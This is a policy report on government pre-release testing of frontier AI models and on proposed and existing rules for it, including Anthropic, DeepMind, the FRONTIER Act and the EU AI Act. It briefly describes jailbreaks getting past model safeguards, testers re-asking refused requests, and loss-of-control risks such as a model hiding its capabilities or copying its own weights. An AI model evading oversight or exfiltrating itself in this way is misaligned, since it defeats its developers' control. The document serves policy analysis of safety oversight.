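# Mandatory Safety Testing Before AI Models Are Released, and the Risk That Approval Comes Too Late

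## What pre-release testing is and why governments want it

Pre-release testing means checking an AI model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before people outside the company that built it can use it. The debate is about frontier models. These are general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that are at least as capable as the most advanced models available at the time. Developers already test them extensively, but governments want to run their own tests, or have an evaluator they trust do so, while there is still time to act on the findings.

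The two public bodies that matter most here are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024. CAISI, a Commerce Department unit, started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed the May 2026 agreements described below as CAISI, and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026).

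### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, then trains it further to behave like a helpful assistant and refuse requests it should refuse. During training, engineers save copies, called snapshots, and they may keep a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. The company's staff then start using the model, sometimes long before anyone else can.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, went through this sequence in early 2026. Its system card, the technical report that a developer publishes about a model, describes early signs during training that Mythos would be unusually capable. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February. Outside groups, including government organisations, ran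 their own tests, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

Six weeks of internal use is not unusual. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before release, though they think the gap has since shrunk. They are concerned that this period carries its own risks. An internal model may have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, and outsiders see little of what happens. A rogue employee, or conceivably the model itself, could copy the model's weights (its trained parameters) out of the company's systems. A test just before release would come too late to prevent that.

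Release takes one of two forms. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and offers the public a service, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. It can also release the model in stages. Anthropic released Mythos to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and said it had no plans to make the model generally available (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

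The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. The AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users benefit because they can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it not to change. But the developer permanently loses control of the model, because people can remove its safeguards and share copies that nobody can recall. If a tester finds a serious fault in a closed model a month after release, the developer can still fix or withdraw it. Testing can keep an open-weight model out of circulation only if it happens before release.

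### What the testers look for

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators give the model a harmful task in a safe setting and see how far it gets. UK AISI built one such task, "The Last Ones", in which the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. By early May a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had also completed one of the institute's simulated attacks. The network in "The Last Ones" had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the result shows that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks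 but not how it would fare against good defences.

Developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed for tests like this, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. Otherwise, testers could mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it.

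A safeguard test checks whether a model's refusals can be bypassed. Testers usually try jailbreaks, which are inputs written to trick a model into answering requests it should decline. When the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the American team tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. The British team also used some of its own and routinely got past the safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Safeguards have since improved. By December 2025, the time UK testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a model's safety rules in general, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found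 ways to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

The safeguard result matters more for a closed model than for an open-weight one. A closed model with alarming capabilities may be tolerable if its safeguards hold. Safeguards offer little protection in an open-weight model, because users who have the weights can often train it to stop refusing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused UK testers' requests, the testers simply repeated them a few times.

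Most proposals direct these tests at four risks:

- **Biological weapons**, often grouped with chemical ones: a model might give someone with little training the help of an expert.
- **Cyberattack**: a model might find and exploit flaws in software faster than defenders can repair them.
- **Loss of control**: a model might evade its developer's oversight, for instance by hiding what it can do or copying its own weights elsewhere.
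- **Automated AI research**: a model might speed up the building of its successors beyond the pace at which people can supervise the work.

The last of these is the hardest to test for. Anthropic's threshold is a model that compresses two years of progress into one. The company concluded that Mythos fell short of it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. US government testing has so far concentrated on more tangible dangers. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the focus of that testing as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

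### Testing and permission

Whether a government tests a model and whether it can stop that model's release are separate questions, and public argument often runs them together.

Under voluntary testing, a developer chooses whether to submit its model and may release it whatever the testers find. Mandatory testing legally requires the developer to submit the model, or to run certain tests and report the results, but a bad result does not by itself delay release. Where release approval is also required, the developer cannot release the model until an authority or a recognised tester has cleared it. A government can move from one arrangement to another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first share their own results, independent bodies then take over some of the testing, and regulators eventually decide whether to authorise release.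 A dissatisfied regulator could ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training.

De facto licensing is harder to spot because no law requires approval, but developers in practice wait for the government's consent. There was a hint of this in the spring of 2026, when the White House said it opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to another 70 organisations. Officials cited national security and doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. At the time, no US company was legally required even to submit a model for testing, and Anthropic had not said whether it would contest the government's authority to limit the preview.

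### How the question arose

The usual comparison is with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to US senators an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. The same year Markus Anderljung and colleagues raised the option of requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps even to develop one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study that drew on interviews with 20 experts, recommended an approval gate with the burden of proof on the developer.

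The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) identified a weakness in the comparison. A drug has a stated use, and a trial can establish whether it works and whom it harms, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so nobody can list in advance all the harms to test for. AI Now thought drug-style approval suited particular applications of AI better than the underlying models. Testing for four named risks avoids this difficulty but ignores all other risks. In July 2024, the institute judged that mandatory approval of any kind seemed unlikely in the United States in the near future.

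Voluntary testing moved faster. Major developers had agreed to it in principle at the UK's AI summit in 2023. The British and American governments agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and in August the American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the agreements as a framework for joint research, with feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements, but they did not create a system of permits.

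In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for being very hard to break into, for 27 years. Anthropic chose to hold the model back and said its own safety policy had not required it to. Anyone worried about the next such model had reason to be uncomfortable that the decision had rested with one company.

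On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. This was a sharp turn for an administration that had promised to keep out of the industry's way, as Axios observed in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, went further. He said officials were studying an executive order under which models would be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) circulated the remark widely.

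Taken literally, that is release approval, but Hassett probably did not mean it literally. The fuller version of the story in Insurance Journal (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the order would make testing mandatory, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) questioned what legal authority the president would have to impose it. Within a week, Hassett told viewers that nobody in the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (The Star, *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says*, 2026). The order that President Trump signed in June did not compel companies to share information about their models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). By September, however, senators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington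 block unsafe models*, 2026).

### The case for a gate and the case against

Supporters of compulsory testing argue that a regulator has the most leverage just before release, because the company cannot sell until it complies. AI Now found that the FDA has markedly less power, and a worse record, once a product is on the market. Outside testers can also catch what developers miss. Anthropic admits that it discovered oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Testing before release can also give defenders early warning. UK AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, which is roughly how long software maintainers have before comparable abilities circulate without safeguards. A testing requirement would also produce knowledge. AI Now credits the FDA with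 forcing drug companies to find out how their own products worked.

Critics reply, first, that approval may come too late, since developers replace models within months and a slow review could clear one just as a better or cheaper rival displaces it. CAISI had about 30 staff in the spring of 2026, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). Faster reviews may be less conclusive. The US and UK testers called their 2024 findings preliminary partly because they had little time. Second, critics argue that the rules may favor large companies already in the market, which can absorb the cost of compliance when a small rival may not be able to. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes this danger even though it recommends requiring approval before release. DeepLearning.AI's writers fear regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own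 advantage, in this case against open-source competitors. Both objections apply most strongly to mandatory approval, because a developer can walk away from a voluntary test that drags on, and a small company need not take one at all.

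## Choosing how binding the testing should be

A proposal for "mandatory testing" may or may not make a release wait for the testers. Judging one therefore means looking at five features: what triggers the duty to test, who does the testing, when it happens, how long it may take, and what happens if a model fails. The American proposals that appeared between June and August 2026, in the months after Mythos, differ on all five.

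### Anthropic's framework

On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of duties it wants governments, especially the US federal government, to impose on companies like itself. The duties would apply to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), a common measure of a model's scale, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for the four risks described earlier, from biological weapons to automated AI research, and publish a summary of the results.

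They would also publish a safety framework explaining how they evaluate risks and decide on releases, and certify each year that they had followed it. When they released a model for "general access", they would have to publish a system card if the model was materially more capable than its predecessors in one of the four risk areas, or had materially weaker safeguards. Every six months they would publish a risk report on all the models they offer to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier ones in internal use. They would report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days and run a security programme to protect their model weights from theft. Because the system-card rule covers only general access, the Mythos preview, which went to just over 50 organisations, would not by itself have required a card, though the next risk report would have had to cover it.

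Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to "regularly engage" at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the developer's most capable models, and be able to question the company. It would publish a review of the latest risk report, covering the quality of the reasoning, the redactions, and whether it disagrees with the company about the level of risk. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets, but the evaluator could otherwise publish more or less what it liked.

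The review follows the risk report, which appears twice a year, and isn't tied to a model's release. The framework doesn't require developers to hold a model back until an evaluator has seen it, and it sets no fixed review period. A model released just after one risk report could be on the market for nearly six months before an outsider published anything about it, and the developer might have replaced it by then.

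On enforcement, Anthropic is firm about some things and tentative about others. It recommends fines for developers that skip required evaluations, fail to publish a safety framework or fail to report incidents, and the fines would rise with repeat offences and with global revenue. It also wants a ban on misleading statements and protection for whistleblowers. When it comes to blocking models, it only sets out "possible approaches" and suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter version. In the approach it describes, an agency would read the cards, reports and reviews and look for any of four violations:

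- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do a high-integrity evaluation.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further covered models until it corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict the use of models already released.

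The rule about insufficient time is the closest thing the framework has to a review window. It gives evaluators some protection against a developer that allows them only a few days to test a model. But Anthropic does not define "sufficient", so the agency or a court would have to. The framework also sets no upper limit on how long an evaluator may take, though this matters less than it would under release approval, because the release does not wait for the evaluation. Apart from the fines, the main penalty applies to the developer's next model, and the offending model stays on sale.

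Anthropic also offers ways to limit the agency's power. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for every remedy, with a fast track for imminent catastrophes. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, so that it could act only on the four violations. It would then have no grounds to act if its own experts judged a model unsafe but the developer and a properly qualified evaluator both judged it safe.

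The press coverage could easily have given readers a different impression. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026) compared the proposal to how the government grounds unsafe aircraft. Quartz reported a call for mandatory independent testing and for authority to block or delay deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) used the more accurate phrase "block or deter" in its text, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

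The reporters' aviation comparison has a basis in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published alongside the framework. He proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and wrote that models that fall short of high safety standards should have their release "blocked or reversed". An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, so a slow inspection keeps the aircraft on the ground. Under Anthropic's framework, however, a slow evaluation does not hold up a release, because the agency must find a violation before it can act, and the violation that concerns danger applies to models "as deployed". A first offender's release is therefore more likely to be reversed than blocked.

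Even so, Anthropic went further than its main rival, OpenAI. Under the blueprint OpenAI had published eight days earlier, the evaluator cannot block deployment (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The institute added that most of what OpenAI's regime needs in order to work does not yet exist, including the definitions of its thresholds and the organisations that would do the assessing.

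### Proposals under which release would wait

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a stricter plan on 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, though the strict part comes second. The plan proposes a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokerage firms under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the money. The body would choose and regularly update a set of benchmarks, and treat any model that scored high enough as a frontier model. It would then work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test those models for dangerous capabilities.

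At first, companies would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective and robust, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The rule could cover open and closed models from any country, but would exempt models below the frontier. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) highlighted the watchdog's power to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mount.

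That second stage is full release approval, and Hassabis leaves open the points that would determine how much delay it causes. He does not say whether the voluntary stage's 30 days would become a legal limit once a pass is compulsory, or what would happen if testing took longer. It is also unclear who would decide that the tests had proved effective. *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reported praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, among others. Praise for the general idea does not commit them to the compulsory stage, which neither of the House texts discussed below adopts.

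*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes skipping the voluntary stage. An independent evaluator would have to judge each frontier model safe before it could be released in the United States. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. The evaluator could be CAISI, with its annual budget raised from $15 million to at least $100 million, or an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor that the government licenses to check developers' safety claims.

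Sexton notes that frontier models ship on a timescale of months, while an agency like the FDA can take years. To address this, Sexton proposes that decisions to block or release a model should be "time-bound and reversible" as far as possible. This limits how long a decision lasts, but the memo sets no deadline for the reviewer to reach one.

### The bills in Congress

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives). In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte's office invited comments ahead of a formal introduction. On 23 July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which turns one part of the draft into legislation,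 according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The FRONTIER Act requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on it, including any assessments of catastrophic risk, "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. So a company could release the model as soon as it posts the report. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it, and report regularly on risks from internal use.

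One clause bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and unlike a licensing authority, the department has no power to refuse it on safety grounds. The fine for not having a statement on file is $10,000 a day.

"Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, face the closest scrutiny. Each must retain a licensed IVO, which assesses whether the company's precautions are good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. The IVO reports at least every six months, on a schedule it chooses. If new information undermines an earlier finding, it has seven days to file a supplementary report. The government can also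 demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. These provisions make the six-month interval less of a weakness than it is in Anthropic's framework, but a release still does not depend on any of these reports.

If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. Because the power extends to development, the Secretary could use it before release. The process has these steps:

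1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The provisional order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only on a fresh finding.

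Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violation can lead to prison. A provisional order followed by a final order could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days, which is a large part of the useful life of a model that rivals will displace within months. No court can intervene until the final order, except on constitutional grounds.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers against improvised orders, although an official could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds.

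Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far. He likes that it leaves technical standards to the verifiers instead of fixing them in law. A critic on the forum LessWrong raises a practical worry in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. A new under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules and would then license and supervise the IVOs, but the bill authorises no budget for this work, and its fees cover only the cost of the register.

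The June draft was more generous, with $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It would also have required an IVO for any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue, a far lower threshold. But the summary includes neither emergency orders nor a 72-hour referral, so the draft would have subjected more companies to audits while providing less power to stop them. Sexton's complaint applies to both texts because neither requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

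*House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a June note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the FRONTIER Act pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Neither proposal has become law, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

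### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act already places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is one. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. No authority has to approve the model before its release, but the European Commission can later demand that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses.

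A binding duty can still fail in practice. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The institute thinks one reason may be that the reporting duty depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain.

In the United States, the states have acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists its main requirements for developers of the largest models as standardised safety frameworks, incident reports, internal governance systems and protection for whistleblowers. As in the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when releasing it.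 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that because the companies have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives the government ways to check their claims.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft in Congress closely tracked all three state measures, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. None of these laws, in Europe or America, requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

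The state laws may not last in their present form. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill is meant to address. Anthropic opposes any such override unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework.

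The table sets the main arrangements side by side, with CAISI's existing voluntary agreements as a baseline.

| Arrangement | What triggers the duty | Who tests | When | Limit on review time | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Developer's choice | CAISI | Before and after release | None | Developer may release anyway |
| Anthropic framework | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, plus a revenue or spending test | Developer and outside evaluator | System card at general release; outside evaluation at regular intervals | None, but evaluator needs "sufficient" time | Options include fines, a ban on further models, limits on released ones |
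| Hassabis, first stage | Benchmark scores | Standards body with federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release | None stated | No power to block |
| Hassabis, later stage | Benchmark scores | Standards body with federal agencies | Before release, which waits | None stated | No US release |
| Third Way memo (Sexton) | Scale and capability | CAISI or an IVO | Before release, which waits | None stated | No release; block is temporary where possible |
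| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ operations; IVO for very large developers | Developer and IVO | Report by release; IVO at least every six months | None | Fines for breaches; emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10²⁶ operations; IVO above $500 million revenue | Developer and IVO | Report by release; separate audits | None | Fines for breaches; court injunctions |
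| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | Developer | Continuing duty | None | Fines; Commission can demand withdrawal |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Report by release | None | Fines for breaches |

The column on review time is nearly empty. This is harmless for most of these arrangements, because nobody is waiting for the review, but it is a serious omission in the two plans that would make developers wait for the review before release.

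### The case for each degree of compulsion

Voluntary testing has the advantage of already existing. In the Washington Examiner, one opponent of licensing argued that most frontier developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models before launch, so the government can get early warning without a licensing system. A voluntary tester can also change its methods quickly because it doesn't have to rewrite a rule.

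A developer can withdraw access at will, which Sexton remarks nobody would tolerate in other industries with comparable dangers. Developers are probably most tempted to withdraw when testing matters most, because a company gains most by skipping the test when it expects a bad result or a rival is about to launch.

A voluntary system also does not restrain the government. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to cut off access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, after another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials. Sexton points out that those officials had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the memo regards as similarly capable, received no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions without saying what had changed. The episode shows that a developer can cooperate with voluntary testing and still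 have access to its model cut off suddenly, though a single case cannot show how officials would usually behave.

Developers might be more likely to stay in a voluntary scheme if it gave them something in return than if it relied on their goodwill. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that private bodies under government oversight certify developers who opt in. In return, the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models, which they would lose if they left. But the developer with the riskiest model might still prefer to risk being sued, and people harmed by the misuse of a certified model might lose the right to sue its developer. Anthropic rejects this kind of trade because it thinks compliance should bring no immunity. The FRONTIER Act gives legal immunity to the auditors, except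 for wilful misconduct, and none to the developers.

The next step up is to require testing but not government approval before release, as Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act broadly do. Developers then don't have to wait for permission. Another argument for this approach is that regulators may not yet know which precautions to require. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early rules may entrench the wrong precautions while late ones leave people exposed, and they see compulsory disclosure as a way to gather the evidence needed for better rules. Amodei reports that under Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, fixed lists of requirements tended to waste effort on things that turned out not to matter and to miss some of the biggest risks. Such lists are harder to correct once they are in a statute.

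Compulsory testing still depends on someone competent to check the results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes making the government the main examiner. The government would also accredit private verifiers and eventually assign one to each area of risk. Companies would find it harder to hide a bad result than if they picked their own auditors, but the plan needs a much larger public body than CAISI is today.

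Only release approval requires someone to decide that a model is safe enough before the public gets it. Sexton compares this to how the United States regulates cars, medicines and nuclear energy. Besides causing delays, release approval gives whoever signs the approvals power over the industry. Sexton concedes that the current administration or a future one could use that power for reasons unrelated to safety.

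The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, but not others who had already downloaded the weights. For closed models, compulsory testing and a power to withdraw the model offer much of the same protection without delaying every release, though they cannot undo harm done before the withdrawal.

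## Deciding which open and closed models must be tested

A testing law needs a trigger, a rule that determines which models must be tested. Too broad a trigger makes testers spend time on harmless models, while a dangerous model can reach the public untested if the rule is too narrow. Lawmakers can base the trigger on the amount of computation used to train a model, the size of its developer, what the model can do in tests, or how much it differs from the developer's previous model.

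### Training compute

The most common trigger is training compute, with the line at 10²⁵ FLOP for the EU and Anthropic and at 10²⁶ for California and the FRONTIER Act. A developer can estimate its own figure before training starts:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those are included in the calculation.

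Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well over the European threshold but only about a third of the American threshold of 10²⁶. A model of the same size would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold.

This trigger is easy to apply, and a regulator can use it to plan testing months ahead. But it is only a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that no research finding ties 10²⁶ to catastrophic risk. The number appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and most of the bill's supporters saw the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

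Developers have since learned to get far more out of each operation. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score and estimates training compute where it can:

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training FLOP | Capability score | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
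| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scores far above GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute, and roughly matches Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but Grok 4 would fall below even the European threshold only if its estimate were fifty times too high. If the GPT-5 estimate is right, a 10²⁶ threshold would not have covered GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025.

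Computation at the time of use makes training compute an even weaker measure. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when given more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A count of training operations leaves out both this extra computation and the gain from running many small models together.

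How to count the computation used in training is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation spent on generating artificial training data, or on a run that crashed and had to restart. A developer near the threshold has every reason to choose the answers that keep its model below it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also eventually covers ordinary models, which is why SB 1047's sponsors added a second condition that training must have cost at least $100 million.

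### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Start-ups are exempt. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. This list changes slowly, and an official with no technical training can follow the firms' spending more easily than their training methods.

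Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might own one model that can act skilfully on its own and a weaker one that knows about biological weapons, and the two could be more dangerous together than apart. They compare this to banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it ships.

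This is a good case for applying audits and security rules to whole companies. It helps less with pre-release testing, because the regulator can't tell from a list of companies which releases need a full test. A large developer issues many minor updates, and testing all of them would use up the testers' time. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements will still have to depend on the properties of models.

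A size trigger can also miss a small firm with a strong model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million threshold in Anthropic's revenue test. A spending test might cover such a firm, but an American regulator would struggle to check the accounts of a company in Beijing.

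### Measured capability

A trigger based on test results comes closest to what lawmakers care about. Hassabis's plan uses one, as does President Trump's June 2026 order, which set up a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026).

The difficulty is that someone has to test a model to find out whether it must be tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous findings bring a developer under the law, developers will avoid looking for them. Lawmakers can partly address this by requiring a short standard screen and making it a breach to skip it, though a developer could still run the screen half-heartedly.

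Results also depend on the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and steers its work. Schneier, in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, reports that a Prague company used a much smaller model and a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the few of Mythos's cyber feats that outsiders could verify. The rule would therefore have to specify the tools and computing budget for the screening test, or two testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

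A testing rule also needs a threshold for which models it covers. If the threshold is a fixed level of ability, more and more models will cross it. By late July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the UK institute's 32-step attack, less than four months after Mythos first did. A threshold that rises with the most capable models keeps the number of models to test manageable, but it exempts a dangerous model as soon as better ones exist. Tech Brew found it unclear what "state of the art" meant in the White House's framework for voluntary reviews.

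### Difference from the last model

Regulators can avoid repeating tests by testing only models that differ enough from their predecessors. Anthropic's framework applies this idea to system cards.

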